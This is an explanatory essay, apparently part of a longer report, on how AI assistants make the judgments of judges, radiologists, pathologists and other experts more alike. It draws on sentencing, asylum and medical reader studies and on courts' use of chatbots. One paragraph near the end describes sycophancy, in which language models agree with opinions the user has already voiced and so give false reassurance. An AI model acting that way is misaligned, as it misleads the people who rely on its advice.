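# What is lost when AI assistance makes expert judgments more alike

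## Why experts disagree, and the case for making them agree more

Experts who receive the same case often decide it differently. Judges hand down different sentences on the same facts, pathologists disagree about the same biopsy, and insurance underwriters quote different prices for the same risk. Psychologists call this kind of unwanted variation noise. Artificial intelligence (AI) can reduce it. When many experts consult a system that gives them similar advice, their decisions tend to become more alike, which is called convergence. Convergence removes some error, but it can also remove information, because lawyers, higher courts and researchers learn a lot from seeing where experts differ. How much error and how much information it removes depends on why the experts differed.

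Some of the clearest evidence of expert disagreement comes from courts. In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) sentenced the same union official on paper. He was over 40, had three earlier convictions, and had gone to trial and lost on nine counts of extortionate lending and related tax offences. Every judge worked from the same presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the defendant's history. One judge chose three years in prison, and another chose twenty years and a fine of $65,000. The median was ten years, but of the 45 judges who returned a complete and lawful sentence, at least a dozen gave fifteen years or more and at least a dozen gave eight or fewer. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports the experiment, which the judges had initiated.

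### Bias and noise

Suppose the right sentence for some offence is five years, and two judges share the cases equally. One gives every such defendant three years and the other gives nine, so their errors are minus two and plus four years. Bias is the average error, which here is one year too many. Noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. Each judge's error is three years from the average, so the noise is three years.

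The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained how the two combine in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is true because each judge's error is the bias *b* plus a personal deviation *d*, so the squared error is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average zero across all the judges, so the middle term drops out of the mean, leaving *b*² plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared. For the two judges above, the squared errors are 4 and 16, and their mean is 10, which equals 1² + 3².

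Now suppose both judges use an AI assistant that leans towards severity. The first judge moves up from three years to six, and the second comes down from nine to eight. The bias doubles to two years, but the noise falls to one, so the mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, half of what it was. Each judge is also one year closer to the right answer. Anyone who cares only about the accuracy of single decisions should welcome this assistant, even though it has made the court harsher.

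Squared error treats a year too many and a year too few as equally bad, but a defence lawyer might not. Before the assistant arrived, half the defendants served four years too long, an average of two extra years per defendant. Now half serve one year too long and half serve three, so the average is still two extra years, but every defendant serves too long. The average of the two judges' sentences has also moved away from the right answer, from six years to seven, which matters wherever an institution pools several judgments.

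Noise has several sources. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the term level noise for differences in average severity, as when one judge is tougher than another. Pattern noise arises when judges rank cases differently. A judge who is hard on fraud and easy on robbery may have the same average as a colleague with the opposite leanings, but they will disagree about nearly every defendant. Occasion noise is the variation within one person, who may decide the same case differently when tired or in a hurry. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, illustrate it with invented figures in which Judge Y gives the same case five years on three occasions, while Judge Z gives it four, then six, then two. Real experts can also be inconsistent. In research that Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) review in *(De)Noise*, pathologists assessed the same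 biopsy at two different times, and their two sets of assessments correlated at only 0.61.

Noise squared likewise equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared. If each expert judges each case only once, a settled opinion can't be distinguished from one that would have been different on another day, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise.

For decisions between categories, such as release or detention, researchers often measure inter-rater agreement with kappa, which is 0 when experts agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If two judges each release half of all defendants, chance alone would make them agree on 50 files in 100. If they agree on 80, they agree on 30 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. Kappa can rise without accuracy rising, because two judges who make exactly the same mistakes also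 score 1.

### The sentencing studies

Before 1974, researchers measuring sentencing disparity had to compare different judges deciding different cases, so they could never be sure whether the judges or the cases explained the gap. Partridge and Eldridge removed that doubt by sending identical files to fifty judges, five a week for six weeks. The first twenty were real presentence reports with names and dates altered. In sixteen of those twenty cases, the judges split on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. The split remained in twelve cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each.

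An obvious objection is that the defendants were hypothetical, and judges may be more careless, or more extreme, when nobody will actually go to prison. But the spread barely changed when the comparison was limited to offences familiar across the region and judges with more than five years on the bench. Parole also reduced the differences in practice. The union official's sentences ranged from three to twenty years, but the time before he could first apply for release ranged from one year to six years and eight months. Parole did not reduce disagreement over whether to imprison someone, since even a short term means entering prison and probation does not.

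Level noise was the smaller part of the problem. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen cases and found 29 of the fifty close to the middle on average. All but three of those 29 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in some case and one of the ten mildest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and one consistently lenient. An adviser that corrected each judge's general severity would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place. Ten further files came in two versions to test the effect of particular issues, such as heroin addiction, a guilty plea and an earlier record. The judges disagreed about some of these issues, but settling any one of them would not have narrowed the range of sentences much.

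William Austin and Thomas Williams found a similar spread in a 1977 survey of 47 judges, according to Econlib's review of *Noise*. For one burglary, the judges recommended sentences ranging from thirty days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

In late 1979, Clancy and colleagues had interviewers ask a national sample of 264 federal judges to sentence sixteen invented offenders, all bank robbers or fraudsters. Seven facts described each case, including the offender's age, record and role in the crime, and the researchers balanced the extreme values of each fact across the cases to isolate its effect. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, the facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison time, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, and about two thirds of that reflected judges giving different weight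 to the same fact, above all whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Together, the judges' overall severity and their different weighting of the facts explained about as much of the variation as the facts themselves.

Much of this disagreement had reasons behind it. Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges what they hoped to achieve with four of their sixteen sentences. A majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate gave shorter ones. Because the judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, some may have been justifying it rather than reporting their motive. The cases were also far less detailed than real files, and Clancy and colleagues offered their percentages as indications of disagreement, not as measurements of what happens in court.

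### Asylum

Asylum decisions show the same variation in a very large number of real cases. In the United States, an immigration judge decides whether someone who fears persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by the asylum officers who hear many claims first. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. At one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

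These judges did not decide identical cases, but their grant rates can still be compared where a court assigns cases at random. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a research organisation that publishes American court data, explains why. If each judge hears enough randomly assigned cases, all the judges in a court receive an equivalent mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in their grant rates must come from the judges. Some judges, however, hear mostly detained applicants or applicants from particular countries, and their raw grant rates are misleading.

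The gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC (2016) put the median disparity facing asylum seekers at more than 56 percentage points, which is a better guide to ordinary experience than the gap between a court's two most extreme judges. The extremes are still far apart, though. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) listed one San Francisco judge who had granted 4.8% of claims over six years and another who had granted 97.1%. In New York, grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

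More recently, the average denial rate has risen for reasons unconnected with AI. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges left or lost their posts over two fiscal years, and the administration appointed many new ones. Three quarters of the 130 judges who served throughout 2021 to 2026 also denied a larger share of claims than before. In June 2026 the courts denied 94% of the claims they decided. Judges have little room to disagree when the denial rate is that high, but a measure of spread cannot show whether their decisions are more accurate.

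### The case for consistency

The first argument against noise is that it is unfair. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on which judge a case happened to reach. They add that consistency is also practical, because parties who can predict what a court will do can settle most disputes without a trial.

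Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also argue that noisy errors do not cancel out. If some sentences are too harsh and others too mild, the total number of years served may be about right, but a man who gets nine years where five was right gains nothing from a stranger getting three. Similarly, an insurance company that quotes one customer too high a price and another too low a price loses the first customer and loses money on the second. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that a system with no bias can still be wrong in most of the cases it decides.

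Institutions also fail to notice noise. A biased decision can look wrong by itself, but noise only appears when one compares several judgments. Kahneman's remedy is a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do the same job and measures how much their judgments differ. The audit does not require anyone to know the right answer. When he and his colleagues audited insurance underwriters, executives expected differences of about 10%, but the actual figure was 55%.

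Rules can reduce disagreement, though experts resist them. Congress created federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, partly in response to the kind of disparity the studies had documented, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned roughly to its earlier level and that the judges were happier. He preferred methods that delay an expert's intuition to methods that abolish it. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms can avoid the mental shortcuts behind many human biases, though he grants that they can also reproduce discrimination in the data they learn from. Experimental evidence supports part of this claim. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate apartment prices, and those who saw a machine's advice before revising their estimates became more accurate and more consistent with one another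 than those who only reviewed their own. But the researchers could check the estimates against listed prices, whereas judges have no list of correct sentences to check theirs against.

### What the differences can tell other people

Kahneman and colleagues define noise as *unwanted* variability, and much of the dispute is about which variability is unwanted. Kahneman accepts that nobody wants identical film critics, or a team of specialists who all notice the same thing. His case applies to organisations that ought to speak with one voice. It is harder to say whether a court system is such an organisation. The federal government prosecutes and punishes in a single name, which suggests that its courts are. But Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge they studied could probably have given a rational and consistent account of his sentences, and that there would have been several different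 accounts. If so, part of what the formula counts as noise was disagreement about the purpose of punishment, a question that federal law at the time left largely to the individual judge.

Someone who favours consistency can reasonably reply that a legislature or a commission should settle the argument openly, so that defendants do not suffer for it. Clancy and colleagues recommended something close to this, and saw guidelines as a way to replace the judges' private order with a public one. But the commission would need to know where the judges disagreed, and it would learn that from the variation it meant to remove.

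Disagreement is harder to interpret in real cases than when experts judge identical files. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish the recorded facts that a risk-assessment tool can use, such as age and prior charges, from things only the judge sees. Some of those, such as a defendant's remorse, may be relevant to the decision, while others, such as the judge's own fatigue, are not. An observer who has only the recorded facts cannot easily tell which kind influenced a judge, and an assistant that draws judges towards those facts may suppress the influence of both.

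Even where consistency would be fairer to the defendant, other people can learn from variation in expert judgments which answers are contestable, which experts make mistakes, and what would have happened under a different decision. AI may affect these three kinds of information unequally, so they should be considered separately.

A question is contestable when competent people disagree about it. In the 1974 experiment, every judge chose prison in four of the twenty cases, and the judges divided in the other sixteen. A lawyer who knew which group a client's case belonged to would know whether it was worth arguing for probation. If an AI assistant had recommended the median sentence to all fifty judges and they had followed it, all twenty cases would have looked equally settled. The judges' disagreement was useful but imperfect evidence of which cases were contestable, since occasion noise,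 the variation in a single judge's decisions from one occasion to another, can make a settled question look open.

Differences between experts can also reveal that somebody is making mistakes. If the two Miami judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% received equivalent cases by chance, and each claim had a right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points, whatever the right grant rate was. The gap does not show which judge is at fault, but it gives a supervisor a reason to investigate. If an assistant brought both judges to 45%, the supervisor would no longer have that reason, even if both judges were now wrong about the same people.

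The last kind of information is about what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. A court can see whether a defendant it released goes on to commit a crime, but it cannot see what a detained defendant would have done, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Disagreement between judges offers a way around it. If cases are assigned at random and a lenient judge releases people whom a strict colleague would have held, the later conduct of the lenient judge's defendants gives some evidence of what the strict judge's detainees would have done. The comparison works even when the judges have no good reason to differ, so it can use the arbitrary variation that Kahneman and colleagues have the strongest grounds for wanting to remove.

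## How AI assistance draws expert judgments together

An AI assistant can bring experts' judgments closer together in four ways. It can show every expert the same suggested answer, give unsure experts an easy answer to fall back on, give everyone the same first draft, or direct everyone to the same sources. One assistant may do all four, but each removes a different kind of disagreement, so a safeguard against one may not work against another. Judges use AI too, but most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can show doctors the same X-rays with and without AI and count how often the doctors agree with one another.

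### Anchoring on a suggested answer

Psychologists use the word anchoring for the pull that an answer exerts on people's own estimates once they have seen it. Suppose several experts judge the same case and see the same suggestion *a*, and each moves a fraction *w* of the way from an initial answer *x* towards it. The new answer is:

x′ = (1 − w)x + wa

The term *wa* is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when one expert's answer is subtracted from another's, and the gap between them shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size. The two judges in the earlier example moved from three and nine years to six and eight, as if each had gone two thirds of the way towards a suggestion of 7.5 years. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether or not the suggestion is right. A suggestion of two years would have left them at about 2.3 and 4.3 years, also two years apart.

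If the suggestion lies between the experts' own answers, it pulls high answers down and low answers up. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a trial at five centres in which a computerised decision tool cut CT scans by 6–10% among doctors who ordered many and slightly raised them among those who ordered few, which reduced level noise. A similar trial in Calgary found no significant effect.

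*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which doctors with identical information prescribed very different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. After seeing an AI's suggestion, they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, measured how AI assistance affected agreement between radiologists. Seven radiologists read 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition that makes bones brittle. They first read the images without AI. Eight weeks later, they read them again in a new order after seeing boxes the AI had drawn around suspected fractures. The average kappa between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 for whole examinations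 and from 0.57 to 0.78 for single images.

On average, each radiologist changed 50 answers, 37 of them to match the AI's. Since the radiologists were right on 85% of images and the AI on 82%, they must have agreed on at least two thirds of the images before the radiologists saw the AI's output. The radiologists therefore reversed roughly a third or more of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and at most 6% of those that matched. Some reversals would probably have happened without AI, because more than four fifths of the changes towards the AI were correct, and a more careful second reading would also have moved the radiologists towards the truth. No group read the images twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of assistance.

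The AI that drew the radiologists' judgments together was less accurate than they were. On whole examinations, the AI alone reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the unaided radiologists. Pauling and colleagues compared the AI's output with the radiologists' first, unaided readings and found 86 instances in which at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted it. The radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and marked one that was not there in the other 24. Yet the radiologists' accuracy on whole examinations rose to 90.7% with assistance.

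This happened because the radiologists and the AI made opposite mistakes. The radiologists tended to mark too many fractures, perhaps because missing one has serious consequences for these children, and the AI tended to mark too few. With the AI's help, the average radiologist's false alarms fell from 59 to 36, but the number of real fractures found also fell, from 165 to 159 out of 206. The radiologists agreed more partly because they had stopped marking doubtful places, a few of which were fractures. Pauling and colleagues could identify the 86 conflicts only because the radiologists had first read the images alone. A hospital that recorded only assisted readings would have much less evidence of where its AI went wrong.

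### Why agreement rose in some studies and not in others

In the fracture study, the assisted reading always came second, so practice could have contributed to the increase in agreement. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, avoided this problem by choosing at random whether each pathologist started with or without AI. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals graded 115 larynx biopsy slides as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or invasive cancer, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The average kappa, a measure of agreement, between pairs of pathologists was 0.616 without AI and 0.736 with it. Practice is a much less likely explanation for this difference, so the study is better evidence that AI caused the convergence.

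AI can also make experts more alike by improving the weaker ones. Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, asked five doctors to read 82 hip X-rays of children under eight, first alone and then, four weeks later, with AI. Agreement among the doctors, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from a junior radiologist and two emergency doctors. Their average accuracy score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination) rose from 0.735 to 0.818, while two senior radiologists gained about 0.01 each. Part of the group's disagreement had come from missed fractures and false alarms, and there was little reason to preserve that part.

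In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI system on scans from 100 patients and found that it did not increase agreement between readers. Two experts, two radiologists with moderate experience and two residents (doctors still in training) scored each patient on a five-point scale of suspicion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it.

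| Study | Readers and cases | How the assisted reading took place | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists, 115 slides | Separate session, random order | 0.616 | 0.736 |
| Pauling and colleagues | 7 radiologists, 107 examinations | Eight weeks after the unaided reading | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Huo and colleagues | 5 doctors, 82 X-rays | Four weeks after the unaided reading | 0.49 | 0.61 |
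| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 6 readers, 100 patients | Immediately after the unaided reading | 0.584 | 0.573 |

The studies used different versions of kappa, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

Timing is the most obvious difference. The prostate readers scored each scan, saw the AI's output straight away and then decided whether to revise. They changed only 35 of 600 scores. Residents made 19 of those changes, the middle group nine and the experts seven. Readers who have just settled on a score still have their reasons in mind and must change their decision if they want to follow the AI. The fracture readers instead judged each image afresh after eight weeks, with the AI's boxes in front of them. Recording an independent judgment before the expert sees any AI output therefore seems to block much of the anchoring.

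The six prostate readers also all worked at a specialist cancer centre and knew each patient's age and blood-test results, so they may have had less to gain from the AI. The AI did not significantly improve their accuracy, whereas AI improved accuracy in the other three studies. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite earlier research by Winkel and colleagues, who tested the same software with a gap between sessions and saw kappa rise from 0.22 to 0.36 at one threshold of suspicion. That fits the timing explanation, but Winkel's readers used an older scoring system and started from much lower agreement. Only an experiment that varied nothing but the timing could show whether timing explains the different results.

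The AI influenced the residents somewhat even though they had first judged each case independently. After they saw its output, their ratings of how likely each patient was to have significant cancer rose by about 9%, though most of their five-point scores stayed the same. A scale with few categories can hide small shifts like these.

### Deferring when unsure

Anchoring shifts an expert's answer, but an expert who is unsure may instead stop working on the question and accept the AI's answer. This happens only when the expert is in doubt, so it affects some people and some cases far more than others.

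In the pathology experiment, the software displayed a confidence score with each grade, based on the gap between its most likely grade and the next. The pathologists' agreement (kappa) rose from 0.731 to 0.809 on high-confidence slides but barely changed on low-confidence ones, from 0.522 to 0.533. Because they stayed about as divided as before on the low-confidence slides, their disagreement was still a sign that those slides were difficult.

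The average conceals some serious errors. In 19 of the eight pathologists' 312 assisted readings of slides with invasive cancer, both the software and the pathologist missed it. All 19 involved the same six slides, on which the software's confidence was low. In five of these readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without AI. Two less experienced pathologists accepted software grades as mild as normal tissue. A specialist who also missed a cancer rejected the software's low-grade answer and chose the high grade, a less dangerous mistake. Overall, the AI still raised the share of cancers that the pathologists caught from 83% to 89%.

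*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews studies which found that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, and that novices are more likely to follow wrong advice. If so, deference will move novices' judgments towards the AI's, while many senior experts will keep their original judgments. The gap between the two groups will close only if the AI's answers resemble those of the senior experts.

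It is difficult to prevent deference without also losing good advice. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues trained their readers with a video tutorial and displayed the AI's confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists did not take the score into account. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations make people follow advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

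Showing experts that several AIs disagree reduces deference. In the experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw three AIs' predictions were more likely to correct their own mistakes when all three agreed, and more likely to keep their own right answers when the AIs were split. The two effects offset each other, and accuracy did not differ significantly. A system could also abstain from giving advice where it is unreliable, which would leave experts to disagree on those cases. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* raises the possibility that abstention makes self-confident professionals readier to accept the advice the system does give.

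### Starting from the same draft

Many assistants write a draft for the expert to edit. The expert then has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong, and whatever nobody edits stays the same in everybody's work. The draft can therefore make experts' judgments more alike even when it recommends no decision.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested this kind of assistance with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer give conflicting accounts, the official sends them follow-up questions, which the AI drafted in this study. The researchers had trained it on questions written by officials whom managers considered among the most experienced, so its drafts reflected some of their practice. The eight officials worked on old claims, alternating weeks with and without the AI in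 a randomly assigned order, and produced 788 questionnaires. When they had the AI, they kept its draft unchanged 22% of the time, discarded it about 1% of the time, and edited it in the rest.

The AI did not save significant time, and six reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved AI found no improvement in average quality. It may have narrowed the differences in quality, however. Two officials said that it often suggested topics they would have missed. When nobody had AI, reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' questionnaires to theirs, but that preference disappeared when these two used it. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only two people. The reviewers judged quality and did not compare the questions that different officials asked, so the trial cannot show whether the officials overlooked the same things when they used AI.

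Experiments on writing have measured similarity of content directly. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever attended. Some worked alone, some first received five metaphors from an AI that they could adopt, adapt or ignore, and others had to invent the metaphor themselves before the AI helped them explain it. Dong and Yakura converted each metaphor into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated its similarity to the average of the others on the same topic.

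Receiving ideas from AI made people's metaphors significantly more alike, but receiving help only with the explanation had no significant effect. Among native English speakers, average similarity was 0.421 for people who worked alone, 0.457 for those who received ideas and 0.426 for those who received help only with the explanation. For non-native speakers, the figures were 0.398, 0.451 and 0.409. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, both groups with AI wrote more alike than people without it, so help with the explanation made the writers' style more uniform but left their ideas different.

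The writers had good reason to accept the AI's ideas. A separate panel of 351 people who did not know about the AI rated the metaphors written with its ideas higher for fit and explanation. When the writers were native speakers, the panel also found these metaphors more novel and surprising. Each writer gained a little, but the collection as a whole became narrower. An office that assesses staff one at a time would see the individual gains and could easily miss the narrowing.

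Metaphors have no right answer, and these writers were not professionals deciding cases. Still, the experiment suggests that experts could prevent this convergence by settling the substance themselves before an AI improves the wording. Giving people more than one assistant may also help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed short essays by 247 people. The similarity of their ideas was 0.735 when they wrote alone, 0.748 with one AI assistant and 0.737 with two assistants that had different roles, such as supplying counterarguments and checking evidence. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant, and the two assistants were also different models, so the benefit may not come from their roles. Essay quality improved in both cases, but more of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or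 confused.

### Relying on the same sources

An assistant can also make experts' judgments more alike by choosing what they read. Two doctors who ask it about the same patient may receive the same guideline, and two lawyers the same few precedents. Each expert still reasons alone, but from the same material, so a consideration the assistant leaves out may be missing from all their judgments. If experts wrote down their judgments before consulting the assistant, they would have a record of what they knew beforehand, but it would not show them what the assistant had failed to find.

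The evidence for this route is less direct. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) reports how six AI models responded to four difficult hospital cases. In one case, a patient had to stop taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, before a procedure. Doctors had to decide whether to give a short-acting substitute in the meantime. All six models cited or alluded to guidelines that generally advise against this, and five recommended against it. The sixth, Grok 3, noted that the patient was at higher risk than the people in the main trial, and usually recommended the substitute. If doctors had followed the other five models, most would have agreed with one another, and fewer might have asked whether the trial applied to this patient.

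Models that cite the same source can still give different advice. In another of the cases, about a blood transfusion, GPT-4o and Grok 3 cited guidelines from the same association of blood banks, but GPT-4o usually advised waiting and Grok 3 usually advised transfusing. Shared sources probably produce the most agreement when they state a clear rule.

Local knowledge limits how far AI assistance draws expert judgments together. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians in Kenya described their AI adviser as accurate most of the time but said it sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in the country. A clinician who knows the local pharmacy will correct such advice. An adviser that drew on Kenyan sources would need less correction.

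### How AI can add disagreement

Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) observe that clinicians still differ after decades of standardisation, and that AI seemed to offer a remedy because an algorithm would give the same answer every time. The image-reading software in the fracture, pathology and prostate studies comes close to this because it showed every reader the same output, but a chatbot may give different readers different answers.

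Landon and colleagues asked each model about each case five times, in a new conversation each time. The models split four to two on the transfusion, three to three on whether to restart an anticoagulant after bleeding, and three to three on whether to send a patient home. Some models also gave one answer to a case three times and the opposite answer twice. If such a model really has a 60% chance of giving one answer, two doctors who consult it separately will receive conflicting advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The models date from early 2025, and five repetitions are too few for a precise estimate. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, however, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment for the same patient in all ten attempts, although smaller models gave conflicting recommendations.

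Inconsistent advice doesn't necessarily make experts more inconsistent. Suppose that experts' own answers have a standard deviation of σ, and that the assistant's answers vary between consultations with a standard deviation of τ, independently of the experts' views. If every expert moves the same fraction *w* towards the advice, the variance of their final answers is:

(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

This is larger than the original σ² only if τ² is more than σ²(2 − *w*)/*w*. Since *w* cannot exceed 1, the assistant's answers must vary more than the experts' before they add any noise. For experts who move two thirds of the way, the assistant's standard deviation must be more than 1.4 times theirs. So where doctors already divide evenly on a question, even a model that gives inconsistent answers may do little harm to consistency. It is more likely to create disagreement on questions that doctors would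 otherwise have answered alike.

The advice also depends on how the user asks. Landon and colleagues used brief questions like those a busy doctor might type, and thought that fuller details or a more structured prompt might have reduced the variation. Doctors who describe the same patient differently may therefore receive different suggestions. The language of the conversation may matter as well. Among the non-native speakers who used AI in Dong and Yakura's experiment, those who used it in their own language produced the most varied metaphors, though the comparison was exploratory and the writers chose which language to use.

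Language models also tend to agree with opinions that the user has already expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant preserves more of the differences between its users. In the earlier example of the judges at three and nine years, the assistant's answer to each might now lie halfway between 7.5 years and the judge's own opinion. If the judges still move two thirds of the way towards that answer, they end at 4.5 and 8.5 years, a gap of four years instead of two. Each judge may also feel more certain, because the assistant's agreement looks like independent support. The reader studies could not detect this effect, because their software produced its output without knowing what the reader thought.

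Finally, experts differ in how readily they override AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet lining. They disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* reports that cancer specialists range from those who disregard AI recommendations completely to those who weigh each one. In Kenya, some clinicians relied on the AI adviser for many tasks, while others saved it for complex cases or used it to confirm a decision they had already made.

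Experts can end up further apart when they follow an AI assistant's advice to different degrees, even if it gives them all the same advice. Suppose two judges lean towards sentences of five and six years, and the assistant suggests nine to both. If the first ignores the suggestion and the second moves two thirds of the way towards it, they end at five and eight years, and the gap between them grows from one year to three. If both had ignored it or both had followed it, the gap would not have grown.

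## AI assistance in courts and the direction in which it pulls judges

The studies of X-rays and biopsies compared experts' judgments with and without AI, but such evidence is scarce for courts. Researchers have mostly studied how much judges use AI, and how AI systems decide cases that judges have also decided. The second kind of study gives some idea of the answers judges would converge on if they relied on AI more.

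### How far judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the twelve tools listed. Use has probably grown since then.

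Of the 110 judges who described what they used AI for, only two used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and only three to edit them. Five used it to inform a decision and two to make one. Legal research was far more common, at 30%. The most widely used tool was the AI research feature of the legal database Westlaw, which 38.4% used at least occasionally, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

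AI is more likely to lead American federal judges to the same sources than to give them the same drafts. One judge asked AI broad questions to "help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent". If the same tool steers two judges to the same precedents, they may never find out that they would have chosen different ones without it.

The survey probably understates how much AI is used in chambers, because judges do not always know whether their law clerks use it. Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and some said they were not sure whether others used it. One in five formally prohibited its use in chambers, and one in three permitted it. Judges with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges answered, so the survey provides little evidence about the courts whose opinions bind other judges.

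### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts have a large backlog. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for these courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 129,235 Pakistani court opinions and statutes by keyword, picks the ten best-matching passages and gives them to the model, which cites them in its answer. Every judge who uses it searches the same documents with the same ranking method.

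The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, into three groups. The first group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. Judges in the first group used JudgeGPT much more because of the training, sending about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 in the second group.

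Court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the specific training in early 2024. In the median district, that share was about one in five, which they estimate was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between districts, but it is weaker than a direct comparison of randomly assigned judges, because a district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. The researchers call this result only suggestive, and appeals can fall for more than one reason.

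The trial did not establish whether JudgeGPT made judges more alike. The main text reports averages for groups of judges and for districts, and none of its outcomes measures how much judges differ from one another. The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions, but they assessed quality by comparing each judge's later opinions with the same judge's earlier ones. Judges could have become better writers on average while becoming either more uniform or more varied.

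The chat logs offer some indirect evidence. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked the model to write, edit or format something after they had already settled its conclusion. In another fifth, they handed over more of the work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning without much input from them. In Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors, AI help made people's ideas more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when it only helped to explain them. If judges respond in the same way, the last fifth of prompts carries the greatest risk of making their judgments more alike. The specific training seems to have moved judges towards safer uses, such as improving their own text and summarising documents.

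### Convergence by design in China

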